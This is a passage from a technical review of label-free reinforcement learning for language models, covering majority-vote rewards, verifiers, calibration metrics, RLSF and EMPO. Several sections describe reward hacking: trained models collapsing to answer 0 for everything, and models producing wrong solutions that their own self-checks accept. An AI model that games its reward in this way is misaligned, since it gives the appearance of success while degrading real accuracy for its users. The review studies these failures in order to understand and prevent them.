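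The results depended on the training questions. On 7,500 problems from the MATH collection, training with rephrased questions remained stable, while the ordinary majority reward led to collapse. On the larger DAPO-14k set, training with rephrased questions collapsed too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MATH problems are easier to rephrase in varied ways. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *JURY-RL* that agreement across rephrased questions usually only delays exploitation of the reward, because a shortcut can spread to all versions of a question.

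One such shortcut is to answer 0 to everything, as Rahman and colleagues' model did. This would also earn the full reward from cross-voting. Zhang and colleagues show a similar case from ordinary voting, in which the model correctly works out 142 and then gives 0 as its final answer.

Some of the benefit also came from having more questions. For Qwen3-8B-Base trained on MATH, accuracy on GSM8K (primary-school word problems) was 89.8% with ordinary voting on the original questions. Adding the rephrased questions, each with its own vote, raised it to 93.5%. Exchanging the votes between versions raised it only slightly more, to 93.7%. On AMC problems, however, the exchange accounted for about 1.5 points of the 2-point gain.

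Zhang and colleagues' second method keeps the questions the same but takes the pseudo-labels from the votes of a teacher, a copy of the model whose parameters lag behind those of the model being trained. (Some methods for training stated confidence also use a delayed target.) At each step, the teacher moves part of the way towards the current model, about 1% at first and about 0.01% by the end.

This version remained stable on both training sets. Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on DAPO-14k, reached 91.9% on GSM8K, compared with 64.1% for the ordinary majority reward and 75.9% for the method with rephrased questions. The teacher adds no information from outside the model, and when its majority answer is wrong, training still rewards that answer. But the teacher's votes lag behind the model's answers, so if the model drifts towards answering 0, samples that answer 0 get no reward for a while.

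The runs in Zhang and colleagues' plots last roughly 300 steps, whereas He and colleagues' most stable majority-reward run did not collapse until around step 1,000, so a slow teacher might only delay collapse until after the experiment ends. A frozen teacher would rule out this feedback, but it would also never improve, and it gave worse results. Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on DAPO-14k, scored 88.4% on GSM8K with a frozen teacher and 94.0% with the slow one.

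### Checking answers instead of counting them

A majority vote doesn't depend on the reasoning behind the answers. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model both to solve problems and to judge solutions. After the vote, the model examines several of the samples that gave the majority answer. If it judges most of them wrong, *CoVerRL* leaves the question out of that round of training.

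The verifier also has to be trained without an answer key. Pan and colleagues use the majority answer as an example of a correct solution and the rarest answer as an example of an incorrect one. This can work if most majorities are right. The verifier is given one solution at a time, without a count of how many samples agreed with it, so it has to learn general signs of good and bad reasoning. Those signs may then count against a wrong majority on a particular question. Shen and colleagues object that errors from wrong majorities may carry over into the verifier.

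When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with the ordinary majority reward, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, and the share of correct pseudo-labels stayed at around 70%. With the verifier, more than 90% of the rewards remained correct, and the share of correct pseudo-labels rose from 75% to 88%. Part of that rise may reflect which questions passed the filter. But across three models, first answers were also more accurate than with ordinary voting, by 2.7 to 3.8 points on average. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at judging its own solutions on MATH-500 rose from 54.0% to 86.5%.

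In their own comparison, Lin and colleagues found that CoVerRL beat the majority reward by an average of 3.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 1.0 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.4 for Qwen3-4B. They trained on the test questions, while Pan and colleagues used a separate training set, so the two comparisons measure somewhat different things. Learned verification seems to remove some repeated errors, but the benefit may be small for models that already do well.

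Checking an answer is much easier when the question includes the conditions a right answer must satisfy. In a Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 3, 7 and 25 to reach 46. Finding 25 + 3 × 7 takes some search, but confirming that it equals 46 takes one line of arithmetic. He et al. trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 such puzzles, using each model's own judgment of a solution as the reward.

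Both models improved much more than they did with a certainty reward. Around step 200 the share of correct rewards dropped, apparently because the model had started producing wrong solutions that its own checks accepted. The share then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the number of puzzles solved kept rising. The model did correct errors here, and the extra information came from the puzzle's target number. The 1.7B base model succeeded with only one of two verification prompts. The instruction-tuned version succeeded with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

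Competition problems rarely offer such a simple check. Shen and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, without special training, to judge AMC 2023 answers from a model trained by majority vote, and it accepted 52% of the wrong ones. The result from He and colleagues therefore supports self-verification where checking is easy, but provides little evidence about problems that must be solved again to check an answer.

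Formal proof provides a stricter check for mathematics. In JURY-RL, the majority answer earns a reward only if an automated system translates the question and answer into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and finds a proof that Lean accepts. Each question needs only one check, however many answers are sampled. A wrong majority answer can earn the full reward only if a faulty translation makes the proof about a different question.

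A majority answer without a proof is harder to handle. The answer may be wrong, or the translation or the search for a proof may have failed. Chen and colleagues considered giving every sample zero reward, which would stop training on that question, but chose instead to penalise the majority answer and distribute a reward among the others according to how common they are. If five of eight samples answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 20, and the system can't prove 12, the samples with 12 get a negative reward and those with 15 a positive one. This gives a correct minority answer a chance to become the majority and be proved later. It can also penalise a correct answer that the system failed to prove, or reward a wrong one.

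Chen and colleagues trained three models on mathematics and report that JURY-RL matches training with correct answers on pass@1 and exceeds it on pass@k. The higher pass@k suggests that JURY-RL preserved more variety in the model's answers than training with correct answers did. The method needs no human labels, but it only works on questions that can be stated formally, which excludes most factual questions.

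### Buying a few correct answers

The remaining option is to label some of the training questions. Wang and colleagues used correct answers for 20% of them. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, across six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 base model.

| Training signal | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority reward on all questions | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
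| Correct answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers for a selected 20%, votes for some of the rest (CARE) | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Correct answers for all questions | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Supplying correct answers for a random fifth of the questions made almost no difference. Training on that labelled fifth alone gave better results than training on everything, so the wrong votes on the other questions apparently cancelled the benefit.

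CARE, Wang and colleagues' method, is more selective about both kinds of label. A small classifier uses the model's internal states and the spread and length of its answers to estimate how likely a vote is to be right. CARE keeps the votes on the 10% to 25% of mathematics questions that look most reliable. A second classifier selects which of the other questions to buy answers for, and CARE discards the rest, more than half of the training set.

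The second classifier is meant to find questions where knowing the correct answer would change the update most. Suppose five of eight samples share a wrong answer and the other three are right. Under the majority reward, each wrong sample gets an advantage of +0.77 and each right one gets −1.29. Rewarding the correct answer instead reverses every sign. If none of the eight samples is right, rewarding the correct answer gives every sample an advantage of zero, so the label only cancels a bad update. Buying labels early, before right answers disappear from the samples, should therefore correct more errors than buying them late.

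Wang and colleagues also tested CARE on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out who is lying. Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 3.6% of them after training with the majority reward, 21.0% with CARE and 20.9% with correct answers for every puzzle. Wang and colleagues had set the share of majority votes in CARE to zero for this test, so the result is good evidence for obtaining labels carefully but no evidence about the value of agreement.

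Shen and colleagues used their labels for a separate set of questions to train a checker. In their method, TRUER, a Qwen3 model learns to score individual solutions from 0 to 9, with extra weight on wrong majority answers and right minority ones. They then freeze this checker and use it during training on new, unlabelled questions. If the checker rejects the majority answer, it evaluates the second most common answer. If it accepts neither, the question yields no reward.

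The gain in pass@1 over the ordinary majority reward was smallest for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, from 69.6% to 70.5%, where most rewards had already been correct. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AMC 2023, where nearly half of the rewarded samples had been wrong, pass@1 rose from 49.5% to 60.2%. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the damage comes from wrong votes.

The checker worked mainly as a filter. When Shen and colleagues applied both reward rules to the same 92,160 samples from the MATH-500 run, the checker cut the number of rewarded wrong samples from 4,012 to 1,081. It withdrew the reward from a wrong majority answer without replacing it in 357 cases, and replaced a wrong majority answer with the right one in only 48. It also withheld the reward from 99 correct majority answers.

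A rule that requires the majority answer to lead by ten votes out of 32 did almost as well as the checker on these samples. It removed 75% of the wrong rewards and kept 94% of the right ones, compared with 73% and 98% for the checker. But the samples came from a run that already used the checker. In a run without it, more wrong answers would reach large margins and pass the rule.

In the MATH-500 run, the outcome for a single question can depend heavily on the available samples. In one problem, the task is to find the smallest integer for which √(x − 1)/(x − 2) is defined. The answer is 1, but the model often said 3. The checker rejected 3 and rewarded 1 at three points in training, after which 1 became the majority answer. At the end, 24 of 32 samples were right, while the model trained by ordinary voting answered 3 every time.

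On another problem, the right answer was 2/1005 and the model usually answered 0. The checker rejected 0 at all eight visits, but the few right samples were tied with other answers for second place, and the rules didn't let the checker break the tie. The model never received a reward for the right answer and was still wrong on every sample at the end. On a third problem, the checker correctly rejected 2 and then gave its highest score to 1. None of the samples contained the right answer, 501.

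## Calibration measured after training

Most experiments with agreement rewards measure accuracy but don't check whether the model's confidence still matches it. Zhang and colleagues checked this in *TTCL*, a paper mainly about a way of training stated confidence, using models that the *Co-rewarding* group had trained and released.

### Twelve trained models on five question sets

The released models started from Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The *Co-rewarding* group trained each of these on about 14,000 mathematics problems, once with each of four rewards: the majority reward, low token entropy, self-certainty, and Co-rewarding, which takes its votes from rephrased questions or a slow teacher. Zhang and colleagues tested the 12 resulting models and the three original ones on MATH-500, AMC and three years of AIME. Most of these models were poor at stating a confidence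 when asked, so confidence here is the average probability of the tokens in a response.

The table gives a selection of the results, before and after training.

| Starting model and reward | Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, majority | MATH-500 | 60.6% → 78.2% | 0.911 → 0.962 | 0.305 → 0.180 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, majority | AIME 2025 | 13.3% → 7.5% | 0.912 → 0.937 | 0.778 → 0.862 |
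| Qwen3-8B-Base, self-certainty | AIME 2024 | 13.8% → 20.0% | 0.911 → 0.950 | 0.773 → 0.750 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, majority | AIME 2025 | 4.2% → 4.6% | 0.918 → 0.921 | 0.876 → 0.876 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, low entropy | AMC | 24.1% → 15.6% | 0.855 → 0.887 | 0.615 → 0.730 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Co-rewarding | AIME 2024 | 6.7% → 7.1% | 0.832 → 0.814 | 0.766 → 0.743 |

Mean confidence rose in 55 of the 60 comparisons. Four of the five exceptions came from the Llama model trained with Co-rewarding, and in the fifth, confidence fell by only 0.001. The low-entropy reward raised confidence most, by an average of 4.5 points, followed by self-certainty with 3.5. The majority reward and Co-rewarding each raised it by about 2 points. This order makes sense because the low-entropy and self-certainty rewards directly favor peaked token distributions, and the test measures token probabilities.

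ECE didn't rise and fall with confidence. It fell in 11 of 12 cases on MATH-500 but rose in 27 of 36 on the three AIME sets. Most of this pattern comes from accuracy, although it looks as if the training improved calibration on easier questions and damaged it on harder ones.

### How ECE can mislead

If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' results, ECE and this difference agree to within about 0.001 in all 75 cases, including the untrained models.

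For Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH-500, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.911 − 0.606 = 0.305 before training with the majority reward and 0.962 − 0.782 = 0.180 afterwards. Confidence rose by 5 points and accuracy by almost 18, so ECE fell. On AIME 2025, confidence rose by 2.5 points while accuracy fell by almost 6, which widened the gap by about 8 points. The model became more confident on both sets, so its lower ECE on MATH-500 is not evidence that it became more cautious about the answers it still got wrong.

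The drop in ECE has the same possible explanations as the gain in accuracy. If a base model learns to finish its answers before the length limit, accuracy goes up and ECE goes down, even if its confidence is no better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

Most of the overconfidence in these models was present before this training. Qwen3-8B-Base already had an ECE of 0.778 on AIME 2025. Its mean confidence was almost identical on MATH-500 (0.911) and AIME 2025 (0.912), although it was right about four and a half times as often on MATH-500. Predictable text, such as repeated expressions and routine phrases, keeps the average token probability high even when the solution method is wrong.

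Agreement rates would probably show a larger increase in confidence. In He and colleagues' single-problem runs with the majority reward, they rose from 15% or less to more than 98%. Token probabilities that start at 0.91 can't rise that much, so they may understate how much the majority reward raises confidence. Zhang and colleagues didn't report agreement rates or AUROC for the released models, so we can't tell whether confidence still separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones.

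Whether a model appears overconfident or underconfident can even depend on the measure. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that after supervised fine-tuning, token probabilities tended to be overconfident and consistency-based measures underconfident. An agreement reward is unlikely to cause this underconfidence, since it trains the model to give consistent answers.

Some of the AIME changes are also noisy. Each set has 30 problems, with eight samples per problem, so the fall in accuracy on AIME 2025 means that the number of correct samples fell from 32 to 18.

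Raw ECE can also miss a real change when a model starts out very overconfident. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B for five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions, without votes or rewards, and tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions. Before training, the model had a mean confidence of 0.963 and an accuracy of 57.3%. Training raised its ECE by only 0.015.

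To get a more sensitive measurement, the researchers calibrated the untrained model by dividing its log-probabilities by a constant, called a temperature, chosen to match its confidence to its accuracy. They later applied the same temperature to the trained model, which was then overconfident by 4.9 points. Replacing half of the model's own answers with reference answers left the calibrated model underconfident by 19 points, even though it lowered raw ECE by 0.072, an apparent improvement.

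In the standard run, AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.711 to 0.704, and raw ECE also showed little change. But accuracy on the fifth of questions where the model was most confident fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, which a user who relies only on the most confident answers would have noticed.

### Training with correct answers also raises confidence

None of the 12 released models was trained on correct answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of self-agreement from the effect of reinforcement learning in general. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran something close to the missing control in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained Qwen3-8B, with reasoning mode off, for about 120 steps of GRPO with an answer key. The model's mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its confidence varied less from answer to answer.

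ECE can fall just because accuracy rises, so Ma and colleagues also report positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The table shows averages over five mathematics datasets.

| Confidence measure | | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.776 |
| | After | 60.4% | 0.263 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
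| Stated confidence | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| | After | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

(The paper prints 0.248 for the second ECE and 0.796 for the first AUROC, but its figures for the five sets average to the values above.)

With token probabilities, ECE improved while overconfidence and discrimination both got worse. *CALIBER* (2026) also warns that a method that improves only one of ECE and AUROC can degrade the other. With stated confidence, PCE fell, but AUROC dropped to just above chance. Discrimination therefore worsened more consistently than calibration, declining on average under both confidence measures.

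The levels of these numbers should be read with some caution. Under the paper's formula, PCE can't exceed ECE, but the reported PCE for token probabilities does. Ma and colleagues may have averaged PCE only over the answers in overconfident bins. They also define confidence as the product of all token probabilities, which would be close to zero for a long solution. Values like 0.88 presumably come from an average or from the final answer alone.

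Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that, before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its right responses a higher average log-probability per token than its wrong ones. GRPO training that rewarded only correct answers raised the log-probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them, so the model became more confident even in its wrong responses.

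Other comparisons mostly agree. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) finds that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards hurt calibration, and attributes this to the lack of a penalty for guessing. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), Qwen3-4B was well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning, but GRPO on the same data made its calibration worse. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a milder result, in which GRPO left a very overconfident model about as overconfident as before. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) concludes that calibration has to be trained for directly, because a correctness reward doesn't produce it.

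### Overconfidence from the algorithm itself

GRPO can produce overconfidence even when the reward favours honest probabilities. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models to predict events that involve chance, such as whether reducing a gene's activity will strongly affect a cell. The reward was a proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

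GRPO produced an ECE of 0.239 on simulated data and 0.292 on the gene experiments, while two other reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and RLOO, produced an ECE of 0.04 or less. GRPO did equally well once Bereket and Leskovec stopped dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Accuracy was almost the same under all four methods, but AUROC was lower under standard GRPO (0.75 against 0.82 on the simulated data).

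A group of two shows why the division matters. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model's two samples predict 70% and 90%. If the event happens, the 90% prediction earns slightly more, and its advantage before division is +0.13. If the event doesn't happen, the 90% prediction earns much less, and its advantage is −0.55. On average the two cases almost cancel:

$$0.8 \times 0.126 - 0.2 \times 0.549 \approx -0.01$$

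Dividing by the standard deviation turns these advantages into +1 and −1, which removes the larger penalty for being confidently wrong. The average becomes 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, so training favours the 90% prediction. In the simulation, the models ended up predicting the highest available probability (99%) for every event that was more likely than not, and the lowest (1%) for the rest.

This bias doesn't depend on where the labels come from. Most label-free training uses GRPO, so it may have the same bias wherever the model learns to state probabilities. But removing the division wouldn't fix the majority reward, because that reward isn't a proper scoring rule.

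### What self-agreement adds

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of the samples it rewards, whether the reward comes from a vote or an answer key. Jin and colleagues trace most of the loss of entropy to tokens with positive advantages. Both kinds of training produce such tokens, but they differ in which samples get the positive advantages.

When every sampled answer to a question is wrong, a reward based on the correct answer produces no update, but the majority reward still reinforces the most common wrong answer. This directly trains the model to be more certain of a mistake. Both rewards can also make a model overconfident through what it learns on other questions.

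The available figures fit this account. In Ma and colleagues' run with correct answers, accuracy rose from 27.5% to 42.5% on AIME 2024 and from 20.0% to 29.2% on AIME 2025, enough to lower ECE on both sets despite the higher confidence. When Qwen3-8B-Base trained with the majority reward, accuracy fell on both sets and ECE rose. But the two runs had different starting models, training problems and definitions of confidence. Neither group trained the same model both ways and compared calibration. That comparison would settle how much of the harm is specific to self-agreement.

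Jin and colleagues come closer to a controlled test of certainty rewards. In one run, they added a small term to the answer-key objective. The term pushed entropy down, so it acted as a weak certainty reward. Overconfidence was worse than with the answer key alone, and the gap between right and wrong responses narrowed further. A term of the same size that pushed entropy up had the opposite effect. So rewarding certainty seems to cause some harm of its own.

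Accuracy can also improve without higher certainty. In another of their runs, which held entropy near its starting level, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended above that of the ordinary run. This was possible because the run rewarded correct answers. An agreement reward doesn't allow this, since it can rise only if the samples agree more.

When Jin and colleagues trained models using correct answers, entropy generally fell further if the training data were less varied. He and colleagues advise training on small question sets, the choice that best protects accuracy. If Jin and colleagues' finding also holds for agreement rewards, that choice could produce the most overconfident model.

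Training on a model's own answers doesn't have to raise its confidence. An answer with a probability of 60% will make up about 60% of the model's samples, so training on all of the samples doesn't change the model's proportions on average. Sumit and colleagues show that the expected update is exactly zero. In their standard run, the model still became more certain, because they trained on each answer twice and their sampling method left out unlikely tokens. The entropy of its answers fell by 60% over four rounds, but stayed flat when they removed both features.

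An agreement reward breaks the balance by design, because it favours an answer the model gives 60% of the time over the answers it gives the other 40%. Sumit and colleagues tried a simple version of this selection by training only on the half of the answers in which the model was most confident. The model became overconfident by 4.6 points, while one trained on a random half stayed calibrated to within 0.3 points. They ran this selection only once and call the result a warning.

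They also found a way to correct most of the overconfidence in their experiments without new labels. They rescaled the trained model's confidence until its average entropy matched that of the calibrated starting model. In all but one of the training variants they tried, the resulting ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE from fitting the scale to correct answers. The method works because accuracy barely changed during their training. After agreement training, however, accuracy may have moved by 10 or 20 points in either direction, and returning confidence to its old level would then leave an error of about that size.

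*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that ECE rose without any training when two models repeatedly reviewed and revised their own answers. Fine-tuning for self-correction worsened calibration in one model and improved it in the other.

### A confidence reward that improved calibration

*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewarding confidence can improve calibration. Its method, RLSF, generates ten responses to each question, each beginning with a different likely first token. A response's confidence is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely candidates for each token, averaged over the tokens of its final answer. A separate reward model learns to prefer the more confident responses, and the language model trains against it with PPO. In a simpler version,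 the language model trains directly on pairs of responses ranked by confidence, using direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The results cover arithmetic word problems (MultiArith and GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions (ARC Easy and CommonsenseQA).

| Model and question set | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, PPO | ECE, untrained | ECE, PPO | ECE, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiArith | 79.4% | 78.1% | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.251 |
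| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 53.7% | 58.6% | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.382 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1% | 98.8% | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.105 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6% | 88.1% | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.174 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.161 | 0.051 | 0.188 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% | 61.1% | 0.251 | 0.196 | 0.309 |

The PPO version lowered ECE in four of six cases, most of all on ARC Easy. Gemma was already right on 97% of those questions, so overconfidence can account for at most 3 points of its initial ECE of 16, and underconfidence must account for the rest. Rewarding confidence is a reasonable way to correct underconfidence, but it has little relevance to a model with a mean confidence of 0.91 and an accuracy of 13%.

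Higher accuracy can explain two more of the improvements in ECE. On CommonsenseQA, Phi-2's accuracy rose by 6.7 points and its ECE fell by 5.5. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence stayed at about 80%. Under the same assumption, the Qwen model's mean confidence on GSM8K rose from about 97% to almost 100%, and its ECE fell slightly only because its accuracy rose more than its confidence. The remaining improvement is on MultiArith, where the Qwen model's ECE fell although its accuracy didn't improve, so its confidence probably became more realistic.

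Van Niekerk and colleagues also show one question on which training made the model less confident in a wrong answer without changing that answer. Asked what people gain by thinking hard about a new subject, the model chose "fatigue" over the correct answer, "knowledge", both before and after training. Its probability for "fatigue" fell from 0.993 to 0.712, and its probability for "knowledge" rose from 0.004 to 0.138. Without AUROC figures, it's hard to know how typical this is.

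RLSF's design may also make it safer. The confidence rankings come from a frozen copy of the starting model, and the reward model scores the text of an answer. The model in training therefore can't raise its reward just by assigning higher probabilities to the same text, as it can with an ordinary certainty reward. Easy questions also help, because the most confident of ten answers to them is usually right.

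But the confidence signal alone doesn't account for the improvement. The DPO version, which learned from the same kind of rankings, worsened ECE in five of the six cases. For Gemma, picking the most confident of the untrained model's ten answers gave a lower ECE than RLSF on all three question sets, though it took about ten times as much computation per question. Van Niekerk and colleagues tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that RLSF may reinforce errors when gaps in a model's knowledge make it confidently wrong.

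## Factual questions and free text: semantic entropy and embedding spread as objectives

A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it has to remember the year France and Spain signed a treaty. If it learned the wrong year from its training text, or didn't learn one at all, longer reasoning rarely helps, and an agreement reward adds no information. The reward can still change how often the model gives an answer it half remembers.

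Free text is also harder to score, because one answer may contain dozens of claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures precision, the share of a text's claims that are true, and recall, the share of the relevant true facts that the text includes.

Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 claims, 14 of them true. If training makes it drop five false claims and five true ones, precision rises from 70% to 90%, although the model has learned nothing and the reader gets five fewer facts. Precision also rises if the model refuses to write about obscure people and the average covers only the biographies it writes. Higher precision can therefore come from knowing more, saying less or declining to answer.

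### Training on confidence in each claim

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models to write short biographies and answer medical questions. Their reference-free method scores a text as follows:

- GPT-3.5 splits the text into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello".
- GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, here "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
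- Llama-1-7B answers the question 20 times, and a program groups the answers that match.
- The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group, and the text's score is the average over its claims.

Ten biographies per person give 45 possible pairs. DPO treats the higher-scoring text in each pair as preferred and makes it more likely. A reference-based variant changes only the score, which becomes the share of claims that a fact-checking model finds supported by Wikipedia.

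Under the paper's definition, a claim's score doesn't depend on whether the largest group of answers agrees with the claim. If a biography calls Yo-Yo Ma a flautist and all 20 answers name the cello, the false claim scores 1. The method therefore favours texts about questions the model answers consistently. That should still help on average, since a model probably makes fewer false claims there.

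The abstract reports error rates 58% lower than Llama-2-Chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. These figures are for the reference-based variant. The reference-free variant's error rates were about 39% lower on biographies and 19% lower on medical questions. The table gives the average number of right and wrong claims per text, with precision in brackets.

| Model and task | Before DPO | Reference-free | Reference-based |
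|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 right, 12.2 wrong (57%) | 10.6 right, 2.9 wrong (78%) | 14.8 right, 3.8 wrong (81%) |
| Llama-1, medical | 10.8 right, 6.3 wrong (63%) | 12.3 right, 6.9 wrong (64%) | 10.9 right, 4.5 wrong (71%) |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 right, 5.2 wrong (70%) | 11.3 right, 2.1 wrong (85%) | 17.1 right, 2.0 wrong (90%) |
| Llama-2, medical | 11.8 right, 6.8 wrong (64%) | 11.4 right, 4.8 wrong (70%) | 12.5 right, 3.5 wrong (78%) |
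| Llama-2-Chat, biographies | 19.0 right, 6.4 wrong (75%) | 20.9 right, 4.8 wrong (81%) | 19.9 right, 4.1 wrong (83%) |

Training with the reference-free method halved the length of Llama-1's biographies. They lost about a quarter of their correct claims but three-quarters of their errors, so the model didn't just cut claims at random. Llama-2-Chat's biographies gained correct claims and had fewer wrong ones, which shortening can't explain. The model probably shifted towards facts it had already learned, since the training gave it no outside information about the people in the test.

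Llama-1-7B produced the confidence scores in every experiment, including those on Llama-2, so only the Llama-1 results show what happens when a model trains on its own confidence. In those results, the error rate halved on biographies but barely changed on medical questions. The scorer stayed frozen, as in RLSF, so training couldn't inflate the scores.

Tian and colleagues also tried scoring claims by semantic entropy instead of the size of the largest group. Semantic entropy gave lower precision on biographies (81% against 84%) but higher precision on medical questions (71% against 67%). They had people check the reference-based results but not the reference-free ones, and their evaluation counted claims without testing calibration.

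### Keeping the claims that a probe accepts

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) studies which training texts lead a model to make fewer false claims. Three models of about 7 billion parameters wrote ten texts on each of many topics, which were people, plots or medical terms. A separate model split the texts into claims, a filter removed some of the claims, and another model merged the rest into new training texts. If no claims were left, the training text became a refusal.

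One filter kept claims that a Wikipedia page supported, and the other kept claims that a probe predicted to be true from the model's hidden states, the vectors the model computes while processing the claim. The paper calls these predictions the model's internal beliefs. They don't come from agreement between samples. The probes were trained on Wikipedia-based labels for 151 to 250 topics per subject area, so the method isn't entirely label-free.

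The table shows the results on biographies of people outside the training set. "Supported" is the percentage of claims that the person's Wikipedia page backs up, so some unsupported claims may be true.

| Training texts | Mistral-7B: supported | Claims per answer | Refusals | Llama-2-Chat: supported | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% | 31.6% | 78.1 | 0% |
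| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% | 32.9% | 15.5 | 2.2% |
| Own texts, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% | 42.2% | 15.5 | 5.6% |
| Own texts, Wikipedia filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% | 60.5% | 13.2 | 9.1% |
| Own texts, probe filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% | 65.9% | 12.7 | 11.9% |

The probe filter gave the highest precision for all three models in all three subject areas, though its lead over the Wikipedia filter ranged from 0.1 to 7.9 points. The paper suggests that Wikipedia texts did worse because they contain facts unfamiliar to the model, and training on these facts encourages it to make claims about things it doesn't know.

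Much of the improvement comes from making fewer claims. Mistral went from roughly 19 supported claims per biography to eight, and from about 44 unsupported claims to two or three. A control that kept claims at random produced half of Mistral's gain in precision. Even that control may contain some information about what the model knows, because the other filters determined how many claims the control kept, and so presumably which topics got a refusal.

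The choice of claims matters too. The training texts had the same number of claims in each condition, yet the probe filter beat the random filter by more than 20 points for both models in the table. On plots, Mistral's supported claims rose from about 1.4 to 5.5 per answer, even though its answers got shorter. It refused 32% of those prompts, but it still averaged 3.7 supported claims per prompt if each refusal counts as zero. As with Llama-2-Chat's biographies, the model must have made better use of what it knew.

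Replications on newer models are hard to find. The result fits Tan and colleagues' finding that probes can detect some errors that all samples share, so it supports using internal states more than it supports rewarding consistency.

### EMPO step by step

EMPO rewards each sample according to the size of its meaning cluster. It takes this reward from the current model, so the reward changes as the model does. In *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied EMPO to mathematics and to 18,000 free-form questions from physics, economics and other fields.

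For each free-form question, the model writes 12 answers. A separate model with 1.5 billion parameters groups the final answers by meaning, ignoring the reasoning. Suppose six answers mean that a pressure rises, four that it falls and two that it stays the same. Each answer in these groups gets a reward of 0.50, 0.33 or 0.17 respectively, and GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +0.89, −0.45 and −1.79.

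If cluster *j* has a share *p*ⱼ of the samples, the average reward is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} r_i = \sum_j p_j^2$$

This reaches 1 when there is only one cluster, when semantic entropy is also zero. EMPO only approximates entropy minimisation, because the exact gradient would use log *p*ⱼ as the reward instead of *p*ⱼ, which would penalise rare answers more heavily.

To limit reward hacking, EMPO trains only on questions whose semantic entropy lies between two thresholds. Above the upper threshold, the largest cluster is too unreliable to reward. Below the lower one, the samples already agree, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues warn that more training could make the model overconfident.

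The lower threshold matters only for questions whose answers are nearly unanimous, because when all 12 answers agree, every GRPO advantage is zero even without it. By the time answers are nearly unanimous, training may already have turned a narrow lead for a wrong answer into a large one. The filter stops the model from training directly on a self-consistent error but does not correct the error.

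EMPO brought large gains on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects) and GPQA. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Qwen2.5 base model and test | Untrained | Five worked examples in the prompt | EMPO | GRPO with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MMLU-Pro | 6.8 | 35.3 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 32.1 | 46.8 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| 14B, MMLU-Pro | 32.7 | 51.4 | 58.8 | 59.6 |
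| 3B, GPQA | 11.2 | 13.8 | 20.6 | 17.1 |
| 7B, GPQA | 15.9 | 23.5 | 28.8 | 33.8 |
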